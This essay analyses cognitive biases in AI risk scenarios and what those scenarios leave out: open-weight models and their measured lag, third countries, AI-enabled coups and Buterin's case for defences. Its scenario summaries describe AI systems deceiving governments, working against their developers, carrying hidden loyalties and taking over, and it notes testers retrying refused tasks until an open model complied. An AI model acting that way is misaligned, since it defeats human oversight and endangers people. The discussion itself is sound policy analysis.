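The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. About 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That cannot be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

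Critics object that people may read "bank teller" in this question as "bank teller who is not a feminist", and far fewer people make the mistake when asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Another experiment in the same paper avoids the first objection because each participant saw only one version of the question. In 1982, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, although its question described a narrower event. The invasion provided a reason for the break in relations, which made it easier to believe.

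AI scenarios consist largely of reasons why an outcome might happen. "An AI system causes a catastrophe by 2035" is a bare claim. In a fuller version, spies steal a company's model, the company cuts its safety tests to stay ahead, and the system it releases causes the catastrophe. The fuller version must be less likely, but many readers will probably find it more convincing.

Soares's "multi-stage fallacy" lowers estimates only when people assign a probability to each step and multiply. Someone who reads the same steps as a story does not multiply, and each plausible detail makes the story seem more coherent.

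Merely imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Afterwards, they rated the candidate they had imagined winning as more likely to win.

Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease. Some read about familiar symptoms such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about vague ones such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined the disease with familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who tried to imagine it with vague symptoms thought it less likely, apparently because they took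 the difficulty as a sign that it would not happen. If AI risks work the same way, a theft or a coup will seem more likely when told as a story. The slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe has no characters or decisive moment, so asking readers to picture it could make it seem less likely.

None of these experiments used an AI scenario. Their participants judged car faults, elections, diseases and diplomatic crises, so applying the results to AI is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because the effects appear across very different subjects and among professionals. But many people who read AI scenarios closely look for faults and bring their own alternatives, which the students with the car diagram had little reason to do. In a simple direct test, researchers could show one group a list of six routes to an AI catastrophe and another group the same list with three removed,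 then compare the shares for "all other routes" and the estimates of the total risk.

### When naming more possibilities inflates the total

Prompting people to name what is missing is the obvious remedy, and a number of exercises do this, but the same research shows that a longer list can raise the total risk estimate whether or not the added items are serious. Suppose an analyst puts the risk of catastrophic AI misuse at 4%. Asked separately about criminals, terrorists, state agencies and company insiders, the same analyst might say 2% for each. These add up to about 8%, double the original estimate, even though the analyst has received no new evidence.

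Whether the higher figure is more accurate depends partly on how common the items are. Slovic and colleagues report people's estimates of annual US deaths from each of 41 causes. For the ten rarest, including botulism, measles and tornadoes, the average estimates total 1,797 deaths, compared with 201 in the official figures. For heart disease, people guessed about 24,000 when the true number was 738,000. Breaking a broad category into many rare parts could therefore produce a total that is much too high, while naming a large danger that people underrate would bring their estimate closer to the truth. Official statistics let us check which case applies to a cause of death, but nobody has such figures for AI catastrophes.

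Merely discussing a remote danger can have a similar effect. In the 1970s, biologists raised the possibility that laboratories working with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) might release dangerous new organisms. People first praised them for being responsible, but the public debate then grew heated, and many forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Slovic and colleagues treat this as a general hazard of discussing unlikely events, because discussion makes the events easier to imagine and remember, regardless of the evidence.

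A reviewer who adds pathways to a scenario can guard against this by asking for the total probability before and after showing the longer list. If the total rises, the reviewer should ask which new item accounts for the increase and what evidence supports it. The reviewer should also list, in equal detail, the ways a catastrophe could be prevented or fail to happen. According to support theory, a list that names only dangers will raise the estimate even if every item on it is sound.

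## The missing open-weight models

In *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”…*, AI researcher Andrew Dickson (2025) complained that three influential scenarios had ignored or downplayed open-weight models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, replied in the comments with the reasons for leaving them out.

Dickson calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods and does not support regulating open AI models today. His argument only requires that people can download a model's weights, though he uses the term "open source", which strictly means that developers publish their code and training data too.

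### What the three scenarios contain

Dickson found the term "open source" once in *AI 2027*, in an aside about what activists are discussing. He found neither "open source" nor "open models" in *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, a story posted under the name joshc. Counting words can miss a topic discussed under another name, but Kokotajlo did not dispute the result.

*Situational Awareness* does discuss open models, briefly and in several places, and explains why Aschenbrenner expects them to matter less. He predicted that the leading companies' models would pull ahead of open ones because those companies had stopped publishing their advances, and readers can check that prediction.

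*AI 2027* also had a reason for the omission, but it appeared outside the scenario, in Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander explains that the best open models in the story stay one or two years behind the leading companies, as he believed they were at the time. The intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, also takes only a year or two, so when the companies' models pass the human level, the open ones are only somewhat better than the best models of 2025. Alexander also expected governments to press companies such as Meta and DeepSeek to stop releasing weights once AI became good at hacking.

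Scenarios that omit open-weight models also omit the people who would use them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers decides who gets access, so a scenario about closed models can include only a few companies and governments. Once a company publishes the weights, criminals, small states and hobbyists can affect the outcome.

### Dickson's case for including them

Dickson argues that open models are dangerous even if they are not the most capable, because their risks are harder to control. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, describes the problem in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. After an open release, users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them, and the developer cannot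 take the model back. Dickson's main example is virology, where leading models were already approaching expert level. If superintelligence was three years away, he asked, what would stop someone from using an open model to make a "supervirus" well before then?

He also expects many more actors to have access, some of them hostile. North Korea, Iran or Russia may never train one of the most capable models, but each could combine a year-old open model with its own hackers, computers and armed forces. They might be especially tempted to do so if they feared a permanent shift in world power. Other people might run AI agents without safeguards to make money from cyberattacks, or deliberately hand control to an AI. The companies in *AI 2027*, by contrast, are morally compromised but mostly want to avoid violence and preserve the international order.

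Finally, Dickson argues that a slowdown could make open models more dangerous. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the public gets access to superintelligent AI in mid-2028, and the story does not mention the open models available by then. Slowing the leading companies may reduce the risk that they lose control of their own systems, but it also delays any superintelligence that people are counting on to police the misuse of weaker models.

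### The exchange with Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo replied that *AI 2027* predicts no superviruses between 2025 and 2027 because open models would not be good enough to make one on their own and few groups would want their help. He said he would become much more concerned if Dickson could show him, for example, ten groups that wanted to build such a virus and lacked only the expertise. Alexander is less definite and says the scenario leaves open whether an early bioterrorist could succeed through luck and a little help from a weaker model.

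Dickson also asked about assassinations by drone. Kokotajlo answered that an assassin could fly the drone by hand, and that any AI on board would be a tiny image-recognition model, not a language model. This seems right, and it removes one of Dickson's examples.

Dickson then turned to the scenario's events from 2028 to 2030. In February 2028, testers ask a model called Safer-3 for the most dangerous thing it could do. It offers plans for making and releasing "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules, which would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models are a year behind, anyone could get such plans by February 2029. Dickson raised the same problem for loss of control, asking how a rogue AI could threaten the whole species in 2028 while an equally capable one, running on strangers' computers, deserved no mention in 2029.

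Kokotajlo answered that the rest of the world would have changed by then. A minor company might release an equivalent of the February 2027 model in 2028, though he did not think this was guaranteed. By that time an "army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military. With access to US intelligence agencies' data, they would probably discover a terrorist group before it could finish a weapon. If someone did release mirror life, the superintelligences would know how to stop it or at least protect people. He wrote that a year is already a long time in AI, and that during an intelligence explosion it is so long "that it means irrelevance". He added that he was not confident about this and that his team had thought about it only a little.

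When Dickson asked why the story left all of this out, Kokotajlo said that space had been very limited. He thought that in the ending where the company races on, its AI would realistically carry out first strikes on terrorist groups and rival companies that posed a real threat. But he thought most of them would not pose one, so it "didn't seem worth talking about".

This answers Dickson's question about 2029. How dangerous an ability is depends on what defences exist, so a model that could cause a catastrophe in one year might be manageable in the next. But the answer relies on mass surveillance and possibly armed attacks on companies, and policymakers using the scenario would want to know about both. Including open models would change what governments have to do in *AI 2027*, though it may not change the ending.

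Kokotajlo also encouraged Dickson to write a counter-scenario that includes what *AI 2027* left out. Three pages branching off from the original would be enough. The request is fair, since Dickson mostly asks how the world gets through certain years and does not work out what would happen. But a counter-scenario would not settle the argument, because each writer would still choose how fast AI improves.

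### Why the speed of progress matters so much

The dispute depends on two lengths of time, both measured from the arrival of a closed model with a dangerous ability. L is the lag until the first open model has the same ability, and T is the time until defences can cope with it. If T is longer than L, anyone can use the ability for a period of T − L before the defences are ready. The table shows this period for some invented values.

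| Lag of open models | Defences ready after 6 months | After 12 months | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | 8 months | 56 months |
| 7 months | none | 5 months | 53 months |
| 12 months | none | none | 48 months |

Kokotajlo assumes that open models lag the leading ones by about a year and that progress is very fast, so in his version the defences arrive before open models catch up. When progress is fast, a few months' difference in the lag can decide whether there is a dangerous period at all. But if the defences take five years, there is a long dangerous period whether open models are four months behind or twelve, which is why Dickson's argument is strongest for a slowdown. If the slowdown binds only the leading companies, the lag would also shrink as open developers caught up.

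Dickson doubted that a year's lag would make open models irrelevant and asked for surveys or research papers to support the claim. Kokotajlo agreed that the answer depends on the speed of the takeoff (the progress from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence) and referred Dickson to the research Kokotajlo's team had done for *AI 2027*. He knew of no survey and said he would not trust one, since hardly anyone had thought seriously about the subject.

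### How far behind open models are

Researchers can measure how far open-weight models lag much more easily than they can predict how fast a takeoff would be. The research institute Epoch AI lists its results in *Open-weight models*. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested individual open models.

| Measurement | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
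| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Overall capability of GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

All of these lags are shorter than the year that Dickson and Kokotajlo discussed. Much of the difference probably comes from how the lag was measured, so it does not show that open models suddenly caught up. Dickson took his figure from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, and Epoch's later average of three months covers the time when he was writing.

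For the May 2026 figure, Epoch AI combined many tests into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule counts near-ties as matches. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The true gap may be larger still. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and that the leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the private test WeirdML, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. At that ratio, a four-month gap would be nearly eight months. The analysis also cautions that outside providers may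 run open models badly, which would make the gap look too large.

To test hacking ability, UK AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from four months earlier. One network required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months. The open models' safeguards hardly hindered the testing. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers tried again a few times.

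These results do not show that open models will keep pace. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI has measured came in April 2026, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and UK AISI said it could not predict from its findings whether open models would make similar jumps. In July, a preliminary assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well below the most recent frontier models.

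### What a short lag settles

The measurements contradict Aschenbrenner's expectation that open models would fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades his main predictions, calls this expectation the "clearest miss". The measurements also weaken Alexander's argument for leaving open models out. If the explosion takes a year and open models are six months behind, they will be well beyond the 2025 level when it ends.

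Kokotajlo could still be right, because the gap in ability can grow even if the lag stays the same in months. If AI research sped up tenfold, a four-month lag would equal 40 months of progress at the old pace, more than the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. His story also depends on the lag between open models and the systems a company uses internally. Outsiders can't measure that lag from published models, and Alexander expects companies to release few new models during an intelligence explosion.

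A short lag does not guarantee that developers will keep releasing weights either. Dickson described Meta as ideologically committed to open releases, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark model of April 2026 as available only through the company's own interface. Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai was holding back the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work, but by October Epoch AI ranked it as the best open model for hacking. Government pressure of the kind Alexander predicted has been weaker so far, at least in Washington. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House's framework for reviewing new models explicitly does not restrict open models after release.

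The lag also doesn't measure how many people want to do harm. Kokotajlo's question about the ten groups is a good one for engineered viruses, because few people seem to want them, but it is much less reassuring for hacking. Alexander points out that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. In an October 2026 report, Epoch AI described how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Criminals have an obvious motive to do the same.

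Open models can also help defenders, so leaving them out does not always make a risk estimate too low. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), signatories including Amazon and AMD argue that open-weight AI can strengthen competition and reduce risk. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

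In its scenario set, the Centre for Future Generations credits open-weight models with supporting innovation and preventing the concentration of power, but warns that they require strong defences against misuse. One ending of *AI 2027* leaves control with the few people who own the AI, and that ending might be less likely if capable open models remained in circulation. Alexander disagrees, because he does not think open models could act as a check on a superintelligence.

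### Open models and *AI 2040*

Dickson's argument about slowdowns applies directly to *AI 2040*, in which governments delay superintelligence by ten years. The AI Futures Project's announcement does not mention open-weight models, although that alone doesn't show what role the full scenario gives them. In the comments on the announcement, one reader raised a closely related objection, that limits on giant data centres would not be enough if researchers published an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Another replied that the plan includes significant efforts to slow progress in algorithms. One of the plan's authors was open to restricting what researchers may share, if there were the political will, but worried that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

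Downloaded weights are harder to deal with than unpublished ideas. An agreement on large data centres could stop developers from training bigger open models, but it would not remove the copies people already have. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. People can also improve such models cheaply. A commenter on Dickson's post cited a small open model that became competitive with frontier models, though only in high-school mathematics, after about $4,500 of extra training. Inspectors can find a data centre used for a multibillion-dollar training run, but they would have little chance of noticing a $4,500 project. A plan for a ten-year slowdown therefore has to specify which open releases should stop before it begins and how the world will cope with the models already released.

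## Countries and power holders missing from US–China race scenarios

Open-weight models would give many more governments a role in the AI Futures Project's two scenarios, *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, where people in Washington, in Beijing or at a few companies currently make nearly every important decision. These people control most of the advanced AI, but other governments may be able to supply it, delay it or demand something in return for cooperating. A plan that assumes they can't could fail for that reason.

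### Who makes the decisions

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, only a few choices change the plot on the way to the ending in which the race continues. China's General Secretary begins merging the country's AI research in mid-2026, and in February 2027 Chinese leaders order the theft of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. The US president considers nationalising OpenBrain but holds off on the advice of technology executives. In October a whistleblower reveals that a newer model, Agent-4, may be working against the company, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. China then offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue that America shouldn't stop while it is winning, and the president agrees. After that, AI systems steer both governments.

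Other countries appear in the story, but nothing they do affects the outcome. OpenBrain has promised to show Britain's AI safety institute its models before deployment, but it counts only public releases as deployment, so Britain learns nothing about the unreleased ones. Russia tries to steal Agent-2 and fails. After the leak, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them, but no pause follows. The main text of this ending never mentions the governments of Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands, although companies in all three supply the chip industry. It mentions no government in Africa, Latin America or the Gulf either. OpenBrain pays billions of dollars to people who record themselves doing long tasks, which become training data, but the story doesn't say where those people live.

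In *AI 2040*, the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, thinks this would be easy because the few companies that design and make such chips are in the two countries or in "client states kept on very short leashes". Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, would be one of these client states. Other countries join later as observers without a real vote. They follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls this a "nice gesture" that the plan doesn't strictly need, since no other country can do much with AI.

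| Actor | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2040*, in Alexander's account |
|---|---|---|
| US president | Backs OpenBrain and refuses a pause | Proposes the deal |
| China's leaders | Order the theft, later ask for a pause | Accept the deal and help enforce it |
| AI companies | OpenBrain leads; its US rivals lobby too late for rules to slow it | Continue to train models, below a shared limit |
| Taiwan | Makes over 80% of American AI chips; Chinese hawks want to move against it | Its factories sell only to licensed customers |
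| Britain and other close US allies | Get limited access to an older model | Observers |
| European Union countries | Protest and demand a pause | Observers |
| AI systems | Deceive both governments and take over | Work under guard, then gain the final say over nuclear weapons around 2040 |

In *Why Europe Must Build Sovereign AI Or Risk Irrelevance*, the blogger ignacyr calls Europe's role in the plan recommended by *AI 2040* "close to non-existent". Alexander's account also gives Europe almost no part in decisions, but it does give European countries some benefits and the small task of helping to monitor the special zones to which the plan confines the fastest economic growth. Ignacyr's claim is plausible but not established, because both texts are secondhand accounts of a plan with more than a dozen supplements, and European governments may have duties that neither writer mentions.

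### What the two-state frame assumes

*AI 2027* describes each side's position by how many months it is behind OpenBrain. This single measure works only if everyone is trying to build the same thing. It leaves out a country that makes the best chip-making machines or has several hundred million customers.

The story also assumes something like a finish line, in that officials on both sides believe a small lead in AI will soon become a decisive military advantage. This belief determines the outcome of the October 2027 vote. The safety team wants to bring back an older, weaker model until the team understands what Agent-4 is doing, and the main argument against this is that DeepCent is only two months behind. If a two-month lead mattered less, the committee would have less to lose by pausing and might well have voted the other way.

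The third assumption is that nobody else has leverage. In the story, American companies hold 70% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027 and China holds 10%, so the remaining 20% must be elsewhere. That share is as large as OpenBrain's and twice China's, yet its owners never act.

This may matter less than it seems, because those chips presumably belong to many owners and a competitor needs more than chips. In the story, Russian spies steal algorithmic secrets but can't use them because Russia has no serious AI project. To compete, a third bloc would have had to pool its computers and researchers years earlier. A third developer might have increased the risk by speeding up the race and giving spies another target, or reduced it by offering both rivals a pause that neither would accept from the other.

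Suppliers need time to affect a US–China race. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chip-making machines, the factories that already have them would continue to make chips. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from superhuman programming to superintelligence in nine months, too quickly for such a ban to have much effect. Taiwan could act faster by stopping deliveries of finished chips, but OpenBrain would keep the ones it had. In *AI 2040*, the slowdown lasts a decade, so suppliers would have years to withhold machines, sell to other customers or demand better terms. Leaving them out is therefore a more serious fault in the *AI 2040* plan than in the *AI 2027* forecast.

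Friedman criticises this omission most directly in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, the European Union and the countries that host data centres would all bargain over access to technology, exemptions and security guarantees. He is especially critical of a proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. The data centres would be deliberately vulnerable, so that each side would keep the deal knowing the other could destroy its investment. He objects that this vulnerability could tempt either side to strike first in a crisis, and that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia merely as convenient locations.

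By a rough calculation, third countries could withhold more computing power than the plan Alexander describes allows for. He reports that the plan is expected to locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest is estimated to need more than a decade to become dangerous. *AI 2027* puts 20% of the world's computing power outside American companies and China. If the owners of a tenth of that refused to register, they would hold 2% of the world total, more than the 1.5% the plan would leave unlocated. An open refusal would be easier to spot than a secret bunker, and the two powers could cut off the supply of new chips. But they would still have to respond, and Alexander doesn't explain how they would do so.

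*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the Consortium, the body through which the countries would run the agreement. The essay argues that the Consortium's decisions would depend on bargaining power and that there is little reason to expect them to be wise. It also argues that the plan lacks a procedure for settling a dispute before one side destroys the other's data centres. Smaller members would need such a procedure even more, because they can't threaten anyone.

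### The case for concentrating on two countries

Race scenarios have reason to focus on the US and China, since the most capable closed models come from American companies and the open models closest to them come from Chinese ones such as Z.ai and DeepSeek. ignacyr, who wants Europe to matter more, estimates that OpenAI has raised about 60 times as much money as Mistral, the leading European developer. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, a study by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), also concludes that Europe is behind on the key measures and has only limited leverage over the companies and countries that produce AI.

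A reader on the AI Futures Project blog expected many competing AI systems of different sizes rather than a contest between states. Kokotajlo replied that AI has strong returns to scale, meaning that the biggest projects gain disproportionately, and that this effect will intensify once AI begins to speed up AI research. If he is right, a middle power that starts late will keep falling further behind.

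Even proposals to bring in more countries often place them on one side of the US–China race. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. The US government has formed its own supply-chain group, Pax Silica. According to The National (2026), it had 24 members by June 2026 and planned a scheme to speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama. Washington probably needs its suppliers more than *AI 2040* assumes, since governments don't usually offer privileges to countries that have no choice, though the group could also be evidence that Washington has already secured their cooperation.

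*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) calls for a more independent course, in which "bridge powers", countries outside the two leading ones, develop advanced AI together. It cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. It accepts that the frontier is increasingly led by two countries, and warns that the chance to change this will pass as the bridge powers grow more dependent. It disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about whether anyone can still act, and less about the present situation. Airbus caught up with established American companies, but this took decades.

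### Whether China is in the same race

US–China race scenarios also assume that China wants superintelligence, or soon will. Public evidence from 2025 points mainly to other priorities. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Chinese government wanted AI to drive economic growth, spread through the domestic economy and depend less on foreign technology. It also notes that China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely, and in February 2025 launched a counterpart to the British and US AI safety institutes. In August, China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy. A document from a US–Chinese dialogue, published by the National Committee on US-China Relations (2025), describes this policy as part of a plan for growth through the digital economy.

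This doesn't refute *AI 2027*, because its General Secretary starts with much the same priorities. He prefers manufacturing, distrusts software companies and commits to the AI race only in mid-2026, when hawks in the party persuade him. A growth policy from 2025 is weak evidence of what Beijing would do if it believed that an American company was a few months from superintelligence. The General Secretary's change of mind is more doubtful. Friedman reports that the FAQ for *AI 2040* also assumes that Chinese leaders don't yet appreciate the importance of superintelligence and will change course when they do. He argues that they might understand the risk and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that foreign inspectors can examine.

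This affects the deal as well as the race. To attract China, *AI 2040* offers it access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Friedman points out that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject, while Beijing would see a deal that kept America's lead as containment. Inspectors can detect violations, but they can't make a country want the agreement. According to Friedman, the plan's authors individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening, and they estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly damaged within ten years.

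Chinese researchers don't necessarily want to include more actors. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at a university in Beijing, published essays on AI safety, artificial general intelligence, military uses and disinformation after the Chinese and US governments had announced that they would resume official talks on AI. The essays are meant to help both countries make progress together, so they emphasise cooperation more than *AI 2027* does, but they still concern China and the United States.

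### Five scenarios instead of one race

The Centre for Future Generations makes the race one possibility among several. CFG says that it defined the two dimensions of its scenario set, speed and concentration of development, only loosely. CFG's *AI Preparedness* sums up the five scenarios:

- In Plateau, progress slows.
- In Big AI, a few companies dominate the market.
- In Arms Race, the United States and China compete.
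- In Diplomacy, countries cooperate.
- In Takeoff, AI systems automate their own improvement.

The set gives some actors a role they lack in *AI 2027*. In Plateau, large models stop improving quickly, American investment stalls and Europe builds on open-source work. By 2027 developers are making small, cheap models that run locally and suit particular languages and communities, some of which could be in Africa or South Asia. Countries without giant data centres can make such models. In Big AI, the central actors are companies instead of states.

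CFG's futures differ, so it can ask which policies would help in all of them. It lists twenty such policies and proposes a coalition of Europe with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. A government that had read only *AI 2027* would have little reason to consider such a coalition, since countries other than the US and China achieve nothing in that scenario.

Both dimensions of the scenario set describe how AI develops, so neither distinguishes among countries that mainly supply minerals, buy AI services or lose jobs to AI. The proposed coalition includes no African or Latin American country. The scenarios are also not wholly independent of the story they broaden, because CFG sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*.

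### Leaders as a source of danger

Treating a country as a single player also leaves out the people who run it and their struggle over who controls the AI. Friedman notes that *AI 2040* has an alarmed president reorganise the AI industry within a few years, although Congress, the courts, the states and private owners could all obstruct him. He adds that AI could concentrate power further in China's party-state, even if China never leads the world.

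Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought put that struggle first in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that company leaders, heads of government and senior officials belong among the threat actors, because advanced AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. At present a coup needs many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the state running, and each of them can refuse. AI that can do their work removes this protection.

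They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI company could build secretly loyal systems that pass every test and act on that loyalty only once the armed forces or ministries depend on them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its help with strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons until nobody could stop them. The routes can combine, for example if a president and a company head work together.

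*AI 2027* describes most of the conditions that would let a few people use AI to seize power. Only a small circle knows what Agent-2 can do. OpenBrain dismisses or sidelines employees with suspect political views, as well as some who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they will talk to outsiders. The White House worries that the company is becoming too powerful and considers replacing its chief executive with someone it trusts. By December 2027, in the race ending, Agent-5 could plausibly carry out a coup, but only the AI is plotting, in pursuit of its own goals. If Agent-5 had been perfectly obedient, whoever gave it orders would have had the same opportunity, a danger that the slowdown ending does address.

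Making AI obedient therefore reduces the risk of losing control of it but can increase the risk that the people in control will abuse it. An analyst who counts only the first effect will underestimate the total risk. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems refuse to help with a coup no matter who asks, that independent auditors check the systems for secret loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the most capable models.

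*AI 2040* includes some protection of this kind. AI systems from other companies and countries watch each model, and developers have to be open about their research. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, *AI 2040* expects this openness to make it harder for a company or government to train hidden biases into a model. From about 2040, a trusted AI would also refuse to launch nuclear weapons for someone attempting a coup. The dangerous period is the roughly five years before that, when leaders already have AI at about the level of top human geniuses and the protection depends on two governments being willing to let outsiders inspect their systems.

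The danger may be smaller than Davidson and colleagues fear. Successful coups are rare in rich, long-established democracies, and these routes require AI well beyond what armies and ministries use now. Large organisations adopt technology slowly, which leaves time for objections. In *AI 2027*, for example, the Pentagon's bureaucracy delays the use of OpenBrain's models in 2026. Competition between companies also makes exclusive access harder to keep. These points lower the probability of a coup more for the next few years than for the period the scenarios cover. By then, in *AI 2027*, one company is far ahead and military leaders have agreed to take humans out of the loop.

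Measures that protect against one leader can strengthen another. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* objected that the plan never considers a US government takeover of the AI companies, although voters might welcome one and the Defense Production Act might provide the legal means. A takeover would stop a chief executive from using the company's AI to seize power, but it would also give the president sole control of the country's most capable AI, which Davidson and colleagues describe as one of the conditions for a coup.

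## Missing defences and social reactions

A scenario can also be too pessimistic if it leaves out things that would protect people. In the race ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, an AI kills most of humanity within hours in 2030. Some critics say that better defences would have made the attack much harder. Other critics object to AI scenarios more generally, saying that people would not let things go that far.

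### Buterin's objection

The best-known argument that AI risk scenarios leave out defences is *My response to AI 2027* by Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He accepts the scenario's rapid progress for the sake of argument, although he expects it to take longer. He objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and people with that kind of medicine should be much harder to kill.

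He begins with biology. In the race ending, the AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread silently until a chemical spray triggers them, and drones hunt down the survivors. Buterin lists defences that engineers and biologists are already developing:

- Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps remove germs from indoor air.
- Automatic tests tell people within hours that they are infected.
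- Genetic sequencing picks up unknown viruses in the environment, which PCR tests cannot do because they look for known sequences.
- New treatments prepare the immune system for infections in general.

He roughly guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, these measures would lower that number to 0.83, and the outbreak would die out because the number is below one.

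This works only if the equipment is nearly everywhere. If half of all transmission happens in buildings without it, cleaner air cuts transmission by a factor of only 1.6, the total reduction is a factor of 7.2, and each infected person still infects about two others. Buterin replies that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories and solar panels by 2030, as the scenario assumes, the second-strongest can install lamps, filters and sensors in buildings by then.

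These measures would not stop mirror life or mosquito-sized drones, which the scenario also includes, but Buterin doubts that either could kill everyone so suddenly. He doesn't claim that people would win a biological war. An AI that already holds a powerful position might not attack if the attack had a good chance of partly failing.

An AI could also hack the defences and switch them off. Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run, though many security experts think a determined attacker will always get in. Buterin thinks attackers will have little left to find once developers can run a superhuman bug-finder on their code before releasing it, or have an AI prove mathematically that the code is correct. He expects bugs to survive in unimportant software and in programs whose intended behaviour people can't describe precisely, but not in the systems that keep people alive.

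His main evidence is a trend line of falling bug rates from a survey that he had an AI tool compile, which is weak support for such a large claim. His better argument is that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't write secure code, they are less powerful than described in the scenario. But he grants that attackers would find many holes in the short term if they alone had the bug-finder. A fix also protects only the people who install it.

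The AI might also persuade people that they don't need defences, or that anyone building them is a criminal. Buterin hopes for more varied media and for AI assistants that run on people's own devices and act in their users' interests. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have an adviser almost as clever. A Taiwanese app that checks suspicious messages on the user's phone is an early example of such an assistant. Buterin doesn't expect everyone to have one in time, but thinks it might be enough if the politicians, officials and programmers who make the crucial decisions had one.

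### Who would control the defences

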